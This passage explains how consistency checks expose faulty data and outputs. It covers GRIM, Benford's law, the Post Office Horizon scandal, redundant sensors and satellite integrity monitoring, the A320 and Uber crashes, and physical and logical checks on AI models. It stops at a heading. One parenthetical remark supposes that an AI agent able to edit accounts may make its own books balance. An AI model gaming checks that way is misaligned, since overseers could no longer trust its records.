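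The word "provider" is just as ambiguous. KFF notes that 10 of the 20 largest providers in the government's own example were state or local agencies. An agency with hundreds of staff can bill for more than 168 hours in a week.

A log of model outputs can mislead in the same way. Suppose the invoice log shows 40,000 documents read in a month when suppliers sent only 9,000 invoices. The model may have invented some, but the log may also count pages rather than documents, or include every retry after a lost connection. An operator should find out what each row represents before drawing conclusions about the model.

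### Averages that cannot exist

Some impossible figures can be detected without outside knowledge about working hours or eyes. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible.

Suppose 20 people rate a service in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a report gives their average as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.47 is 69.4. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give averages of 3.45 and 3.50, so the ratings cannot average 3.47.

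This constraint is strict, but the error may be in the description of the data. If one person skipped the question, there were 19 answers, and 66 divided by 19 is 3.47. If each person answered three questions and the report averaged them all, there were 60 answers, and 208 divided by 60 is also 3.47. As with the cataract bills, the first thing to check is what was counted.

GRIM also misses many errors. With 20 answers, an average to two decimal places can have only 20 of the 100 possible endings, so a wrong average with a random ending has a one in five chance of passing. With 80 answers, the chance is about four in five. With 100 or more, every ending is possible, so the test can't detect any wrong averages.

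*The GRIM Test*, the paper that introduced the method, describes a trial on 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 reported their data in a way the researchers could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one average that did not fit the stated sample size, and 16 contained several. Most such errors probably come from carelessness. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of methods for detecting invented data, says that an inconsistent average may point to fabrication in rare cases, but that an anomaly is never enough to conclude that somebody cheated.

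Investigators have more reason to look further when they find several impossible figures in related work. Researchers applied GRIM and a similar test for standard deviations to four articles about pizza from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, a group that studied eating habits. According to *Statistical heartburn*, the tests could work because almost all the averages came from groups of fewer than 100 people. Crone and Green report at least 150 inconsistencies and impossibilities. After this and other investigations, journals retracted 15 of the lab's studies.

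An operator could run GRIM on a language model's summary of customer ratings, as long as the log also records how many customers answered.

### Benford's law is only an expectation

Fraud examiners also look at first digits. In many collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share that begin with the digit a:

share = log₁₀((a + 1)/a)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers start with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. A sum that grows by a steady percentage helps show why. It has to double to get from 100 to 200, but grow by only about 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it starts with 1 for much longer than it starts with 9. Crone and Green describe how Benford collected 20,229 numbers from 22 areas, including river lengths and death rates, and found that the pattern fitted them well.

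Examiners compare the first digits in a set of accounts with these shares, since people who invent amounts may not reproduce the pattern. Benford's law is a soft expectation, because an honest company could have no invoices that begin with 1. No set of amounts is impossible under the law in the way that an average of 3.47 is impossible for 20 whole numbers.

Benford's law doesn't apply to numbers in a narrow range, such as adults' heights in centimetres, nearly all of which begin with 1. Crone and Green add that the values should ideally run from 1 to 100,000, should not be heavily rounded or cut off, and should number at least 250. The law also fails for assigned numbers, such as invoice numbers, and for prices that cluster around a few values.

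Fixed prices can cause a large deviation from Benford's law. Suppose 900 of a company's 1,000 invoices follow the law exactly and the other 100 are for an €80 subscription. About 146 invoices will then begin with 8, whereas the law predicts 51. The difference is nearly fourteen times the standard error, too large to reasonably attribute to chance, even though every invoice is genuine.

A check based on Benford's law can also miss serious errors. A model that ignored the decimal comma on every invoice would inflate the company's recorded spending a hundredfold without changing any of the first digits.

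### When the Post Office read software errors as theft

The British Post Office did serious harm by misreading totals that appeared to show missing cash. It used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by sub-postmasters, most of them self-employed. Horizon calculated how much money a branch should have. When the branch had less, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible, and it prosecuted many of them.

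Cash at the end of the day should equal cash at the start, plus money received, minus money paid out. If it doesn't, something is wrong, but an examiner can't tell from the size of the gap whether the cause is theft or a software error. If the software records a £3,000 delivery of cash twice, the accounts will show £3,000 more than the safe contains, exactly as they would if someone had stolen £3,000.

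Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found that faults in the Post Office's Horizon system had produced "illusory" gains and losses in branch accounts. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* to the first volume of his report, a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that the later version of the system had this problem. Payne (2025) reports Williams's conclusion that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted people. According to the BBC, more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly accused. At least 59 victims contemplated suicide, and ten of them attempted it.

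The illusory gains are interesting because theft doesn't explain them. An examiner who found unexplained surpluses as well as shortfalls would have had a good reason to suspect the records. A more direct check would have been to compare each disputed entry with evidence from outside Horizon, such as the signed receipt for a cash delivery. Another printout from Horizon could only repeat the figure in dispute. (The opposite result needs the same care, since an AI agent that can edit the accounts may make its own books balance.)

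### From a flag to an audit

Fang and Gong present their flags as a first step towards better-targeted audits. Guyer and colleagues take the same view of unusual Medicaid bills. They write that rapid growth in home care may mean that a state has helped people move out of nursing homes, or that criminals have stolen residents' identities and are billing in their names. An examiner can tell which only by investigating.

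*How Do Efforts to Crack Down on Providers Suspected of Medicaid Fraud* (Schapitl and Veuger, 2026) follows two providers of mental health and addiction services in Washington, DC. In the summer of 2025, officials noticed that one provider's claims were growing unusually fast and that the other kept submitting claims for a client who had died. A wider review found more than 2,000 claims for people who were dead or incarcerated.

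The city's Medicaid department suspended payments to the first provider in October 2025, as federal rules require once officials find an allegation of fraud credible. Two months later it made an exception and let payments resume. More than a year after the first red flags, both providers were still waiting for a hearing, due in December 2026.

An auditor has to check even a claim that arrives after a client's death, because the provider may have billed late for a visit made while the client was alive. The auditor needs the date of the visit, the date of death and a record from outside the billing system showing that the visit happened.

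## How do engineers find a faulty sensor by comparing it with others?

An auditor who doubts a bill has to find another record of the same visit, but engineers can prepare in advance by installing more sensors than they need, so that they can check the readings against each other.

Take a water pipe that splits into two branches, A and B, with a flow meter on the inlet and one on each branch. The inlet meter reads 100 litres per second, meter A reads 60 and meter B reads 47. All the water that enters the junction has to leave it, so the branches imply an inlet flow of 107. The gap between a measurement and the value that the other measurements imply is called a residual. Here it is

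100 − 60 − 47 = −7

Real meters are never exact. Suppose each has a standard error of 1 and their errors are independent. The standard error of the residual is then √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3, or about 1.73, so the residual is about four times its standard error. Working meters would produce a residual this large about once in 19,000 readings, so something is almost certainly wrong.

The equation doesn't show what is wrong. The inlet meter may read 7 too low, or either branch meter may read 7 too high. All the meters may also be right, if a side pipe missing from the plan is feeding water into one of the branches. A leak would not explain the gap, because less water would then come out than went in. Engineers distinguish fault detection, noticing that something is wrong, from fault isolation, finding the faulty part. A single balance equation allows only detection, as did the Post Office's cash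 balances.

Identifying the faulty meter requires another equation. Suppose branch B has a second meter further along, which reads 40. The two meters on B should agree, but they differ by 7, about five times the standard error of √2. The readings now violate both equations. If only one meter is faulty, it must be the first meter on B, because it is the only one that appears in both.

If the extra meter had read 47, the second equation would have held, and engineers could have ruled out both meters on B. The fault could still have been in either the inlet meter or meter A. Engineers could never tell which from these four meters alone, because an inlet meter that reads 7 too low produces the same residuals as a meter A that reads 7 too high.

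The same arithmetic works on a log. If 9,000 invoices arrived and the log shows 5,400 sorted as goods and 3,900 as services, the residual is −300. Counts have no random error, so even a residual of −1 would need an explanation.

### The general method

With hundreds of sensors, engineers write all the equations as one:

y = Hx + e

- y is the list of n measurements, here 100, 60 and 47.
- x is the list of m unknown true quantities. The pipe has two, the flows in A and B, since the inlet flow is their sum.
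- H is a table of numbers with one row for each measurement and one column for each unknown. It gives the readings that perfect meters would show. The inlet's row is (1, 1), because it measures both flows together, and the rows for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- e is the list of n measurement errors.

In *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, Joerger and Pervan (2016) split e into noise, which is always present, and a fault, which is zero when everything works. They also rescale the measurements so the noise in each has a standard error of 1, as it already does in the pipe.

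The true flows are unknown, so engineers estimate them by least squares, which chooses the estimate x̂ that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the readings y and the fitted values Hx̂. For the three meters, this gives 57.67 for A and 44.67 for B, which implies 102.33 at the inlet. The gaps, called least-squares residuals, are −2.33 at the inlet and +2.33 on each branch. They are all the same size, so they don't show which meter is faulty.

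The squares of these gaps add up to 16.3. When there is no fault and the noise is normally distributed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with n − m degrees of freedom. That is the number of spare measurements, which is one for the pipe.

The engineer sets the alarm threshold by choosing how often to accept a false alarm. For one false alarm in 1,000 readings, the threshold is 10.8, and the pipe's 16.3 sets off the alarm. For one in 100,000, the threshold is 19.5, and the same readings pass. The higher threshold would also miss a 7-litre fault in one meter about 65% of the time, compared with 23% for the lower one.

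This threshold depends only on the noise, so an engineer who knows the noise can set it without having seen a fault. Engineers can measure a flow meter's noise in tests, but there is usually no comparable figure for a language model's answers.

To isolate the fault with four meters, we can leave out each one in turn and fit the other three again:

| Meter left out | Sum of squares for the other three |
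|---|---|
| Inlet | 24.5 |
| A | 24.5 |
| First meter on B | 0 |
| Second meter on B | 16.3 |

With the threshold at 10.8, the readings are consistent only when we leave out the first meter on B. At 19.5, they would also pass if we left out the second meter on B instead. A procedure that accepted any passing set could then discard a working meter and keep the faulty one.

### Errors that no residual can show

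Some errors fit the equations perfectly. Let c be any change in the flows, and suppose the meters' errors happen to be exactly what that change would have caused, so that e = Hc. Then

y = Hx + Hc = H(x + c)

These are the readings that perfect meters would give if the flows were x + c. Least squares returns x + c, which is wrong by c, and the residuals are all zero, however large c is. If there is also noise, the residuals are the same as the noise alone would produce.

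Joerger and Pervan express the same fact with a matrix Q, which turns the measurements into n − m independent balance checks. Because QH = 0 by construction, a fault of the form Hc changes none of the checks. For the three-meter pipe, Q is the single row (1, −1, −1) divided by √3, which gives the balance equation we started with.

If the true flows are 100, 60 and 40, and the inlet meter and meter B both read 7 too high, the readings are 107, 60 and 47, which still balance. One cause can easily produce errors that balance. If somebody calibrated all three meters on the same faulty test bench and each reads 10% high, they will show 110, 66 and 44, which also balance. In the invoice log, if a bill in Hungarian forints is recorded as euros, its line amounts will still add up to its total.

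Adding more meters from the same bench would not help. A comparison can reveal a shared error only if it includes a source that the error doesn't affect. The same difficulty arises when AI models check each other.

### Checking satellites against each other

Satellite navigation uses residual tests to protect aircraft. A receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites and turns these times into distances. It then solves for four unknowns: the three coordinates of its position and the error of its own clock. The equations are close enough to the form y = Hx + e once the receiver has a rough position to start from.

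A satellite with a faulty clock gives a wrong distance. According to Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011), an article in an online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, clock faults were the most commonly reported kind in the US Global Positioning System (GPS). Ground controllers could take up to a few hours to identify and report one, because their stations did not see every satellite all the time. The article gives the chance of a failure as about 1 in 10,000 per hour, while some flight operations allow a risk of only 1 in 10 million. For those operations, the receiver can therefore miss only about one failure in a thousand.

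Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) is the method by which a receiver checks the satellites against each other. What it can do depends on how many are in view:

- Four satellites give four equations for four unknowns. Some position always fits them exactly, so the residuals are zero even if one satellite is badly wrong.
- A fifth satellite provides a spare equation, and the receiver can detect a fault. It cannot safely continue, because removing a suspect leaves four satellites and no way to check them.
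- With six, the receiver can remove a suspect and still test the remaining five.

Joerger and Pervan describe exclusion as a repeat of the detection test. After an alarm, the receiver tries leaving out different satellites and tests whether the remaining set agrees. If no set passes, the aircraft has to break off the approach. The receiver can continue with any set that passes, but it may have excluded the wrong satellite. Exclusion therefore reduces interrupted landings but increases the risk of following a wrong position.

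### What a protection level promises

A pilot needs to know how wrong the position could be without an alarm. RAIM gives this limit as a protection level. *GPS EASY Suite II*, an article in the trade magazine *Inside GNSS*, defines the horizontal protection level as the radius of a circle around the true position that is assured to contain the position the receiver indicates. "Assured" here means with a stated probability.

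The three-meter pipe shows roughly where such a number comes from. If the threshold is set for one false alarm in 1,000, a fault of 11 litres per second in meter B would go undetected about once in 1,000 times. It would shift the fitted flow in B by two thirds of its size, or 7.4 litres per second. Faults in the other two meters shift that flow by only a third of their size. So a single faulty meter that shifts the fitted flow in B by more than 7.4 litres per second will almost always set off the alarm. A protection level for the flow in B would be about 7.4 litres per second, plus an allowance for ordinary noise.

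For aircraft, the dangerous event is a large position error without an alarm. Joerger and Pervan add up its probability over all the faults that the receiver considers, including the case of no fault:

risk = sum over all cases of P(error exceeds the limit and no alarm, given the case) × P(the case)

Any fault that the receiver does not check for adds its full probability to the total risk, as if it were certain to cause harm. These faults have to be very rare to keep the total within the permitted risk.

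Engineers can calculate the protection level without the measurements themselves. Inside GNSS lists the inputs as the noise, the geometry of the satellites and the permitted probabilities of false alarms and missed faults, so engineers can work out before an approach whether the satellites will be good enough for it. However, the protection level can be wrong if these inputs are wrong, and Navipedia notes that RAIM usually assumes that at most one satellite is faulty.

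### Advanced RAIM in 2025 and 2026

The single-fault assumption becomes less safe as the number of satellites grows. A receiver that uses one system, such as GPS, typically has five to ten satellites in view, according to Joerger and Pervan. A receiver that used GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou together would have 25 to 35.

Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) is meant for such receivers. *Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (She, Misovec and colleagues, 2023) explains that ARAIM can allow for several faults at once, including a single fault that affects many satellites of the same system. Each system is to broadcast data on how often its satellites fail, whereas the older method in effect used fixed values.

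*Advanced RAIM* (Berz, 2026), a presentation for the International Civil Aviation Organization, lists wrong data about the Earth's orientation as one possible cause of such a wide fault. If a control centre sent these data to all its satellites, the positions they report could all be off in a consistent way. The receiver would then calculate a wrong position that fitted every signal from that system, which is an error of the form Hc. Comparison with another system could reveal the error, but two systems might not be enough to show which was wrong, just as one balance equation isn't enough to identify a faulty meter.

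Berz leads the group drafting the international standards. In September 2026 he estimated that the first ARAIM service, which covers horizontal position, would start around 2026, and that vertical guidance for landing approaches would start around 2030. The US and the EU were still developing the broadcast messages for GPS and Galileo, and the receiver standards were unfinished. The first service can start without the broadcasts by using default values. Ordinary RAIM remains essential to most air transport.

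Engineers also use comparison to check the method. She and colleagues report that six groups in the US and Europe wrote their own programs for the ARAIM algorithm and compared the results to find mistakes. Outside aviation, ARAIM is at an earlier stage. According to *Advanced RAIM Safety Development for Rail, Maritime and UAVs Sectors* (2025), developers are considering it for trains, ships and drones.

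### Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean off Canet-Plage, France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany Flight 888T was a flight to check the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors had stopped moving at about 32,000 feet.

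The angle of attack is the angle at which an aircraft meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The A320 measures it with three small vanes on the fuselage, and its computers normally stop the pilot from exceeding a safe angle.

Albright (2016), a writer on flight safety, quotes BEA's final report. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the cruise, locking them at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. BEA found that the monitoring system gave no warning because the two sensors had stopped at almost the same time and angle.

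The fault was barely detectable at first because the two sensors had frozen at a normal cruising angle, and a working sensor would have shown much the same value. The disagreement came later, when the aircraft slowed and its true angle of attack rose.

Three sensors that measure one quantity are also the simplest example in Joerger and Pervan's paper. Suppose sensor 3 correctly shows 15 degrees (an invented figure) while the other two are frozen at 4.2 and 3.8. If we leave out sensor 3, the other two agree to within half a degree, but if we leave out either frozen sensor, the remaining two differ by about 11 degrees. A test that assumes a single fault will therefore detect a problem but identify sensor 3 as the faulty one. The A320's computers rejected the only working sensor because they used a similar rule, which discarded a value that differed too much from the other two.

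To test the stall protection, the crew slowed the aircraft and waited for the computers to intervene. The protection could not work because the angle appeared stuck near 4 degrees. The minimum speeds on the crew's displays were also too low. A stall warning finally sounded at 99 knots and about 2,900 feet, 62 seconds before the recordings end. BEA took the warning as evidence that sensor 3 was working.

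BEA blamed both the frozen sensors and the improvised way the crew carried out the test. Airbus's manual calls for the test at about 14,000 feet, but the crew began it at about 4,000. After the stall warning, the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser stayed in a full nose-up position, and nobody adjusted it by hand. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation adds that neither airline pilot had received specific training for such check flights.

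One comparison on board did reveal the error. The A320 estimates its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The frozen sensors made the first estimate wrong but did not affect the second. The difference triggered the message "CHECK GW" (check gross weight) on a cockpit display, but the crew did not notice it. Checking the invoice log against the bank statement works for the same reason, because an error in the log does not change the statement.

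Two sensors froze together again in 2014, on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona in Spain. This time they showed too high an angle, so the protection pushed the nose down when there was no danger of a stall. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes how a flight computer rejected the data from sensor 3, which was not frozen, because its readings differed from those of the other two. The pilot had to hold the control stick two thirds of the way back to fly level.

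The aircraft's fault display also named sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that used it, and the crew did, but nothing improved. About 15 minutes later, after looking at the individual readings, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 were the frozen ones. Switching off one of the units that used them disabled the protection. The U.S. Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors on this family of aircraft and to test the heating of others.

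## Which physical rules can a model's outputs break?

The A320's computers compared three readings of the same angle. Engineers can sometimes find an AI model's mistakes without a second reading, because some outputs are physically impossible. For example, a model might predict negative rainfall, or its output might show a car vanishing for a fraction of a second and then reappearing.

### Model assertions

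Programmers have long used assertions, which are conditions that should always hold at some point in a program, such as "this list is not empty". If an assertion fails, the program raises an error. Kang and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning. Their model assertion is a function that takes the recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score. Zero means the function found nothing, and a higher score could be the number of cars that vanished from a video and came back. The method only uses the scores to rank cases, so they don't have to be probabilities.

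Several of the rules came from work on traffic video. The model that detected the vehicles had learned from still photographs, so nothing kept its answer for one frame in line with its answer for the next. Kang and colleagues wrote three rules for it:

- *Flicker*: a vehicle should not vanish and come back a moment later.
- *Appear*: a vehicle should not turn up from nowhere for a moment and then vanish.
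- *Multibox*: three boxes should not overlap heavily, since the model has probably drawn several boxes around one vehicle.

A fourth rule, *agree*, compares camera and lidar (the laser range sensor) in self-driving cars. It projects the lidar model's boxes onto the camera image and checks for boxes without a match. Correct outputs can sometimes break the first three rules. For example, a car can pass behind a lorry for a moment, and three parked cars can overlap in a picture taken from a low angle.

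The consistency tool can generate some rules from an identifier, its attributes and a time, T. For traffic video, the identifier follows one vehicle from frame to frame, the attribute is its class, such as car or truck, and T might be one second. One kind of rule requires the class to stay the same, and the other lets the vehicle switch between present and absent at most once in any T seconds. A car may drive into view, but it may not appear, vanish and reappear within a second. The tool also proposes corrections, such as changing an inconsistent class to the vehicle's most common one. To fill in a missing box, the developer can supply a function that averages the positions in nearby frames.

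Kang and colleagues tested the rules in four settings and inspected 50 randomly chosen flags for each rule:

| Rule | Setting | Flags with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| A face that stays in place within a scene keeps its identity, gender and hair colour | Television news | 100% |
| Flicker | Traffic video | 96% |
| Appear | Traffic video | 88% |
| Multibox | Traffic video and driving data | 100% |
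| Agree | Driving data | 98% |
| A heart rhythm does not change and change back within 30 seconds | Heart recordings | 100% |

The television result comes from 50 hours of footage that researchers already knew to be problematic, and high precision is easier to reach where errors are common. The flicker rule was not useful on the driving data, which had only two frames per second.

The researchers also used the flags to choose which frames people should label for further training. On the traffic video, this method needed 40% fewer labels to reach a target accuracy than choosing frames at random or by low confidence, though the researchers ran this test only twice. Training on the tool's corrections, with no human labels, raised the model's score on a standard detection measure from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

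Kang and colleagues measured recall in a small test, using human labels they bought for 1,000 frames of the traffic video. They checked all 469 boxes themselves and found 32 where the labeller had chosen the wrong class. A rule that a vehicle must have the same class in every frame caught four of these errors (12.5%). It misses any vehicle that has the same wrong class in every frame.

### Learned assertions

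Developers have to think of each hand-written rule before it can catch an error. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this work with Fixy, a tool described in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*. The developer only names quantities, such as a box's volume or an object's speed, and Fixy learns from existing labels which values are common. For example, it learns that 30 mph is likely for a car and 300 mph is not.

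Suppose a model detects a truck in two successive frames. The boxes measure 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres, and the truck moves at 2 metres per second. If the learned likelihoods of these values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the truck's score is the average of their logarithms:

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

The number means little on its own, but Fixy uses it to rank the truck against other objects. An auditor looking for objects that human labellers missed starts with the most plausible detections that have no human label, while one looking for the model's mistakes starts with the least plausible ones.

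On a public driving dataset from Lyft, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were objects the labellers had missed, compared with 32% to 39% for a hand-written consistency rule. On the researchers' own data, the gap was much smaller, 76% against 71%, when they sorted the rule's flags by the model's confidence. In the one 15-second scene they audited completely, Fixy had found 18 of the 24 missing objects, a recall of 75%.

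To look for new kinds of model error, the researchers first removed everything that the flicker, appear and multibox rules had caught. Of Fixy's top ten remaining suggestions in each of five scenes, 82% were errors. Many of these errors involved objects that never flickered and lasted too long for the appear rule to catch, but whose boxes changed in an unlikely way.

Learned rules like these only describe what is likely, so a real object that was rare in the old labels will get a low score even if the model detected it correctly.

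### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, published what the car's software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
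| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

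The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it also stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road.

A flicker rule in the narrow sense would not have fired, because the car tracked her until the crash. A rule against the class changing and then changing back, with T set to two seconds, would have fired 4.2 seconds before impact, or between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact if it used only lidar. By my calculation, the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop within its software's braking limits, and it was still more than 50 metres away 2.7 seconds before impact.

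However, the rule works only if an object keeps the same identifier when its class changes. If the woman had received a new identifier each time her class changed, the log would have shown several short-lived objects, none of which changed class. The appear rule might have caught those instead.

Even a correct flag would not have shown that the object was a person or where she was going. If the software had called her a vehicle throughout, the class rule would not have raised a flag. We also don't know how often the rule would have raised one in ordinary traffic. Uber was concerned enough about false alarms that it had programmed the car to hold off emergency braking for one second.

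A residual test might have pointed more directly to the fault, because the software repeatedly predicted that the object would stay where it was and the next measurements showed it somewhere else.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through a newer version and said it would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun to brake more than four seconds before impact. That version included other changes, so the test doesn't show how much keeping the positions helped. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road.

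Engineers could write rules about Uber's log because it listed a class and a path for each object. Many newer systems work with learned representations, which are long lists of numbers with no labeled entries for class or path. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing rules over these numbers directly. It warns that two situations with similar numbers may still differ in what the rule is meant to check.

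Some driving models also write out their reasoning before they plan a path, so a monitor can check whether the two agree. For example, a path that goes straight on contradicts text describing a lane change. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for this on 100 human-annotated pairs of text and path. The test excludes cases where the written reasoning was itself unreliable, and a path that matches its text may still be unsafe.

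### Negative rain and missing air

Forecasts from AI weather models can be checked using totals for the whole planet. A conventional forecasting model solves equations for the movement of air, water and heat. An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, often six hours ahead, and uses each forecast as the input for the next. Unless its developers add constraints, nothing forces its outputs to satisfy the equations.

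The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a machine-learned weather model called AIFS. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version often produced negative rainfall. In some places it also forecast more convective rain, the kind that falls in showers and thunderstorms, than total rain. A program can detect both errors without knowing the actual weather, because rainfall can never be negative and convective rain can never exceed the total that includes it.

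The mass of dry air is a stricter test of the whole forecast, because it should hardly change in ten days. Air pressure at the ground reflects the weight of the air above, so the mass follows from the model's outputs:

dry air = sum over the globe of (surface pressure ÷ gravity − water vapour)

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) calculated this and two other totals for ten-day forecasts started on each day of 2020. The table shows the average drift in per cent per day. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are purely learned models, NeuralGCM combines a neural network with a physics solver, and IFS is ECMWF's conventional model.

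| Model | Dry air | Water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.0023 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.0175 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.0029 |
| IFS | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.0101 |

GraphCast's forecasts lost roughly 150 billion tonnes of air a day, or about 0.003% of the atmosphere's 5 million billion tonnes. NeuralGCM appears to conserve dry air almost perfectly, but Kasteleyn and colleagues took its surface pressure from their reference data, so this result is weak evidence about the model.

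Water and energy are harder to judge because their true totals change, so the researchers compared each model's trend with that of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model. ERA5 does not balance exactly either, because adding observations repeatedly shifts it away from what its equations predict. *WIND* (2026) gives this as one reason why most AI weather models, which learn from ERA5, don't enforce conservation. The water and energy columns are therefore closer to expectations than to hard constraints. The conventional IFS drifted more in energy than GraphCast did.

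A model can also follow a physical rule too closely. In the real atmosphere, temperature and pressure depart slightly from their textbook balance. The AI models' forecasts departed from it less than ERA5 does, and Kasteleyn and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had smoothed away fine detail. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) similarly treats a physical consistency score well above 0.55 as a sign of over-constrained dynamics.

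### Does enforcing a rule improve the forecast?

The newer version of AIFS cannot produce negative rain. Its last step sets negative rain values to zero, and it forecasts convective rain as a fraction of total rain, between 0 and 1, then multiplies that fraction by the total. Moldovan and colleagues did not try to enforce conservation of mass or energy.

Developers can enforce a total by adjusting the whole forecast after each step. The ACE2 climate model multiplies all its rainfall by the same factor so that the water budget balances. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes how related models enforce an energy rule by adding the same amount to the temperature everywhere.

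The constraint on rainfall in AIFS improved the forecasts as well as preventing negative values. The new version could forecast rain about a day further ahead with the same skill. It also had more training data and other changes, so Moldovan and colleagues retrained it without the bound on rain. Its rain forecasts were then about as good as the old version's, so the bound explains most of the gain. They suggest that the bound helps because it turns any negative number into zero, so the model no longer has to predict exactly zero for a dry place. The old system also replaced negative values with zero, but only after training, when this could no longer affect what the model learned.

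The new version still underestimates heavy rain. Forecasting 12 mm when 30 mm fell is a serious error, but it breaks no physical rule.

*Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) reports that adding conservation rules to another model, FuXi, raised its skill at forecasting rainfall by 5% to 7%. The paper attributes the gain to the water rule, which reduced FuXi's tendency to forecast too much drizzle.

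The evidence for ACE2 is weaker. *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which 33.1% of rainfall values were negative without the corrections and none were negative with them. The corrections cut the largest drift in dry air from 1,332 pascals, more than 1% of normal surface pressure, to 0.06. Forecast errors changed much less. In a larger test, the corrections reduced the error in rainfall by 2.6% after one day and made no difference after three days. Over 10 and 30 days, the error was about 2% higher with them.

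Corrections can even hide a model that is getting worse. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, describe how this happened to their own climate model. After each step, their software rescaled the rain:

corrected rain = raw rain × (required total ÷ raw total)

The required rain total comes from the model's own forecasts of evaporation and water stored in the air. If the network halves its rain everywhere, the correction factor doubles and the corrected map stays the same. Training scored only the corrected map, so it could not push the raw amount towards the right value.

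Over 18 passes through the training data, the raw rainfall total went from 4.0% too low to 19.8% too low, and the average correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. The corrected total improved over the same period, from 1.7% too low to 0.5% too low, and every corrected output satisfied the water rule. Someone who looked only at the corrected outputs would have thought training was going well.

A single factor for the whole globe cannot move rain from the wrong region to the right one, though Chapman and colleagues did not show that the corrected forecasts had become worse. They fixed the drift by scoring the raw rain in training and penalizing large corrections. The average correction fell below 1% after one more pass.

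ACE2 uses the same kind of rainfall correction. Zhang and colleagues trained some copies of it with the corrections and some without, then switched the corrections off in all of them. After one day, the copies trained with corrections had a rainfall error about 60% higher than the others. After 10 and 30 days, their error was about 15% lower, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Also scoring the uncorrected rainfall during training removed the disadvantage at three days, the only period for which they report this comparison.

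Once software enforces a rule, passing a check of that rule is no longer evidence about the model. Chapman and colleagues therefore track the raw residual and the size of the correction. Similarly, if software rescales the line amounts on an invoice until they match the total, the log should keep the amounts the model first read and the scaling factor.

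## Which logical rules can a language model's answers break?

Few of a language model's answers can break a physical rule. If someone asks how likely a candidate is to win an election, any figure from 0% to 100% is possible. But each answer limits which answers to other questions can be right:

- *Negation*: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- *Implication*: if one statement follows from another, it must be at least as likely. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) gives a simple example: a model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog should also accept that it is a mammal.
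- *Order*: if A came before B and B came before C, then A came before C.
- *Symmetry*: a change that doesn't affect the right answer, such as rewording the question, should not affect the model's answer.
- *Sums*: if exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities must add up to 100%.

These are hard constraints as long as the questions are about the same facts, so answers that break one include at least one error.

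### A bet that cannot lose

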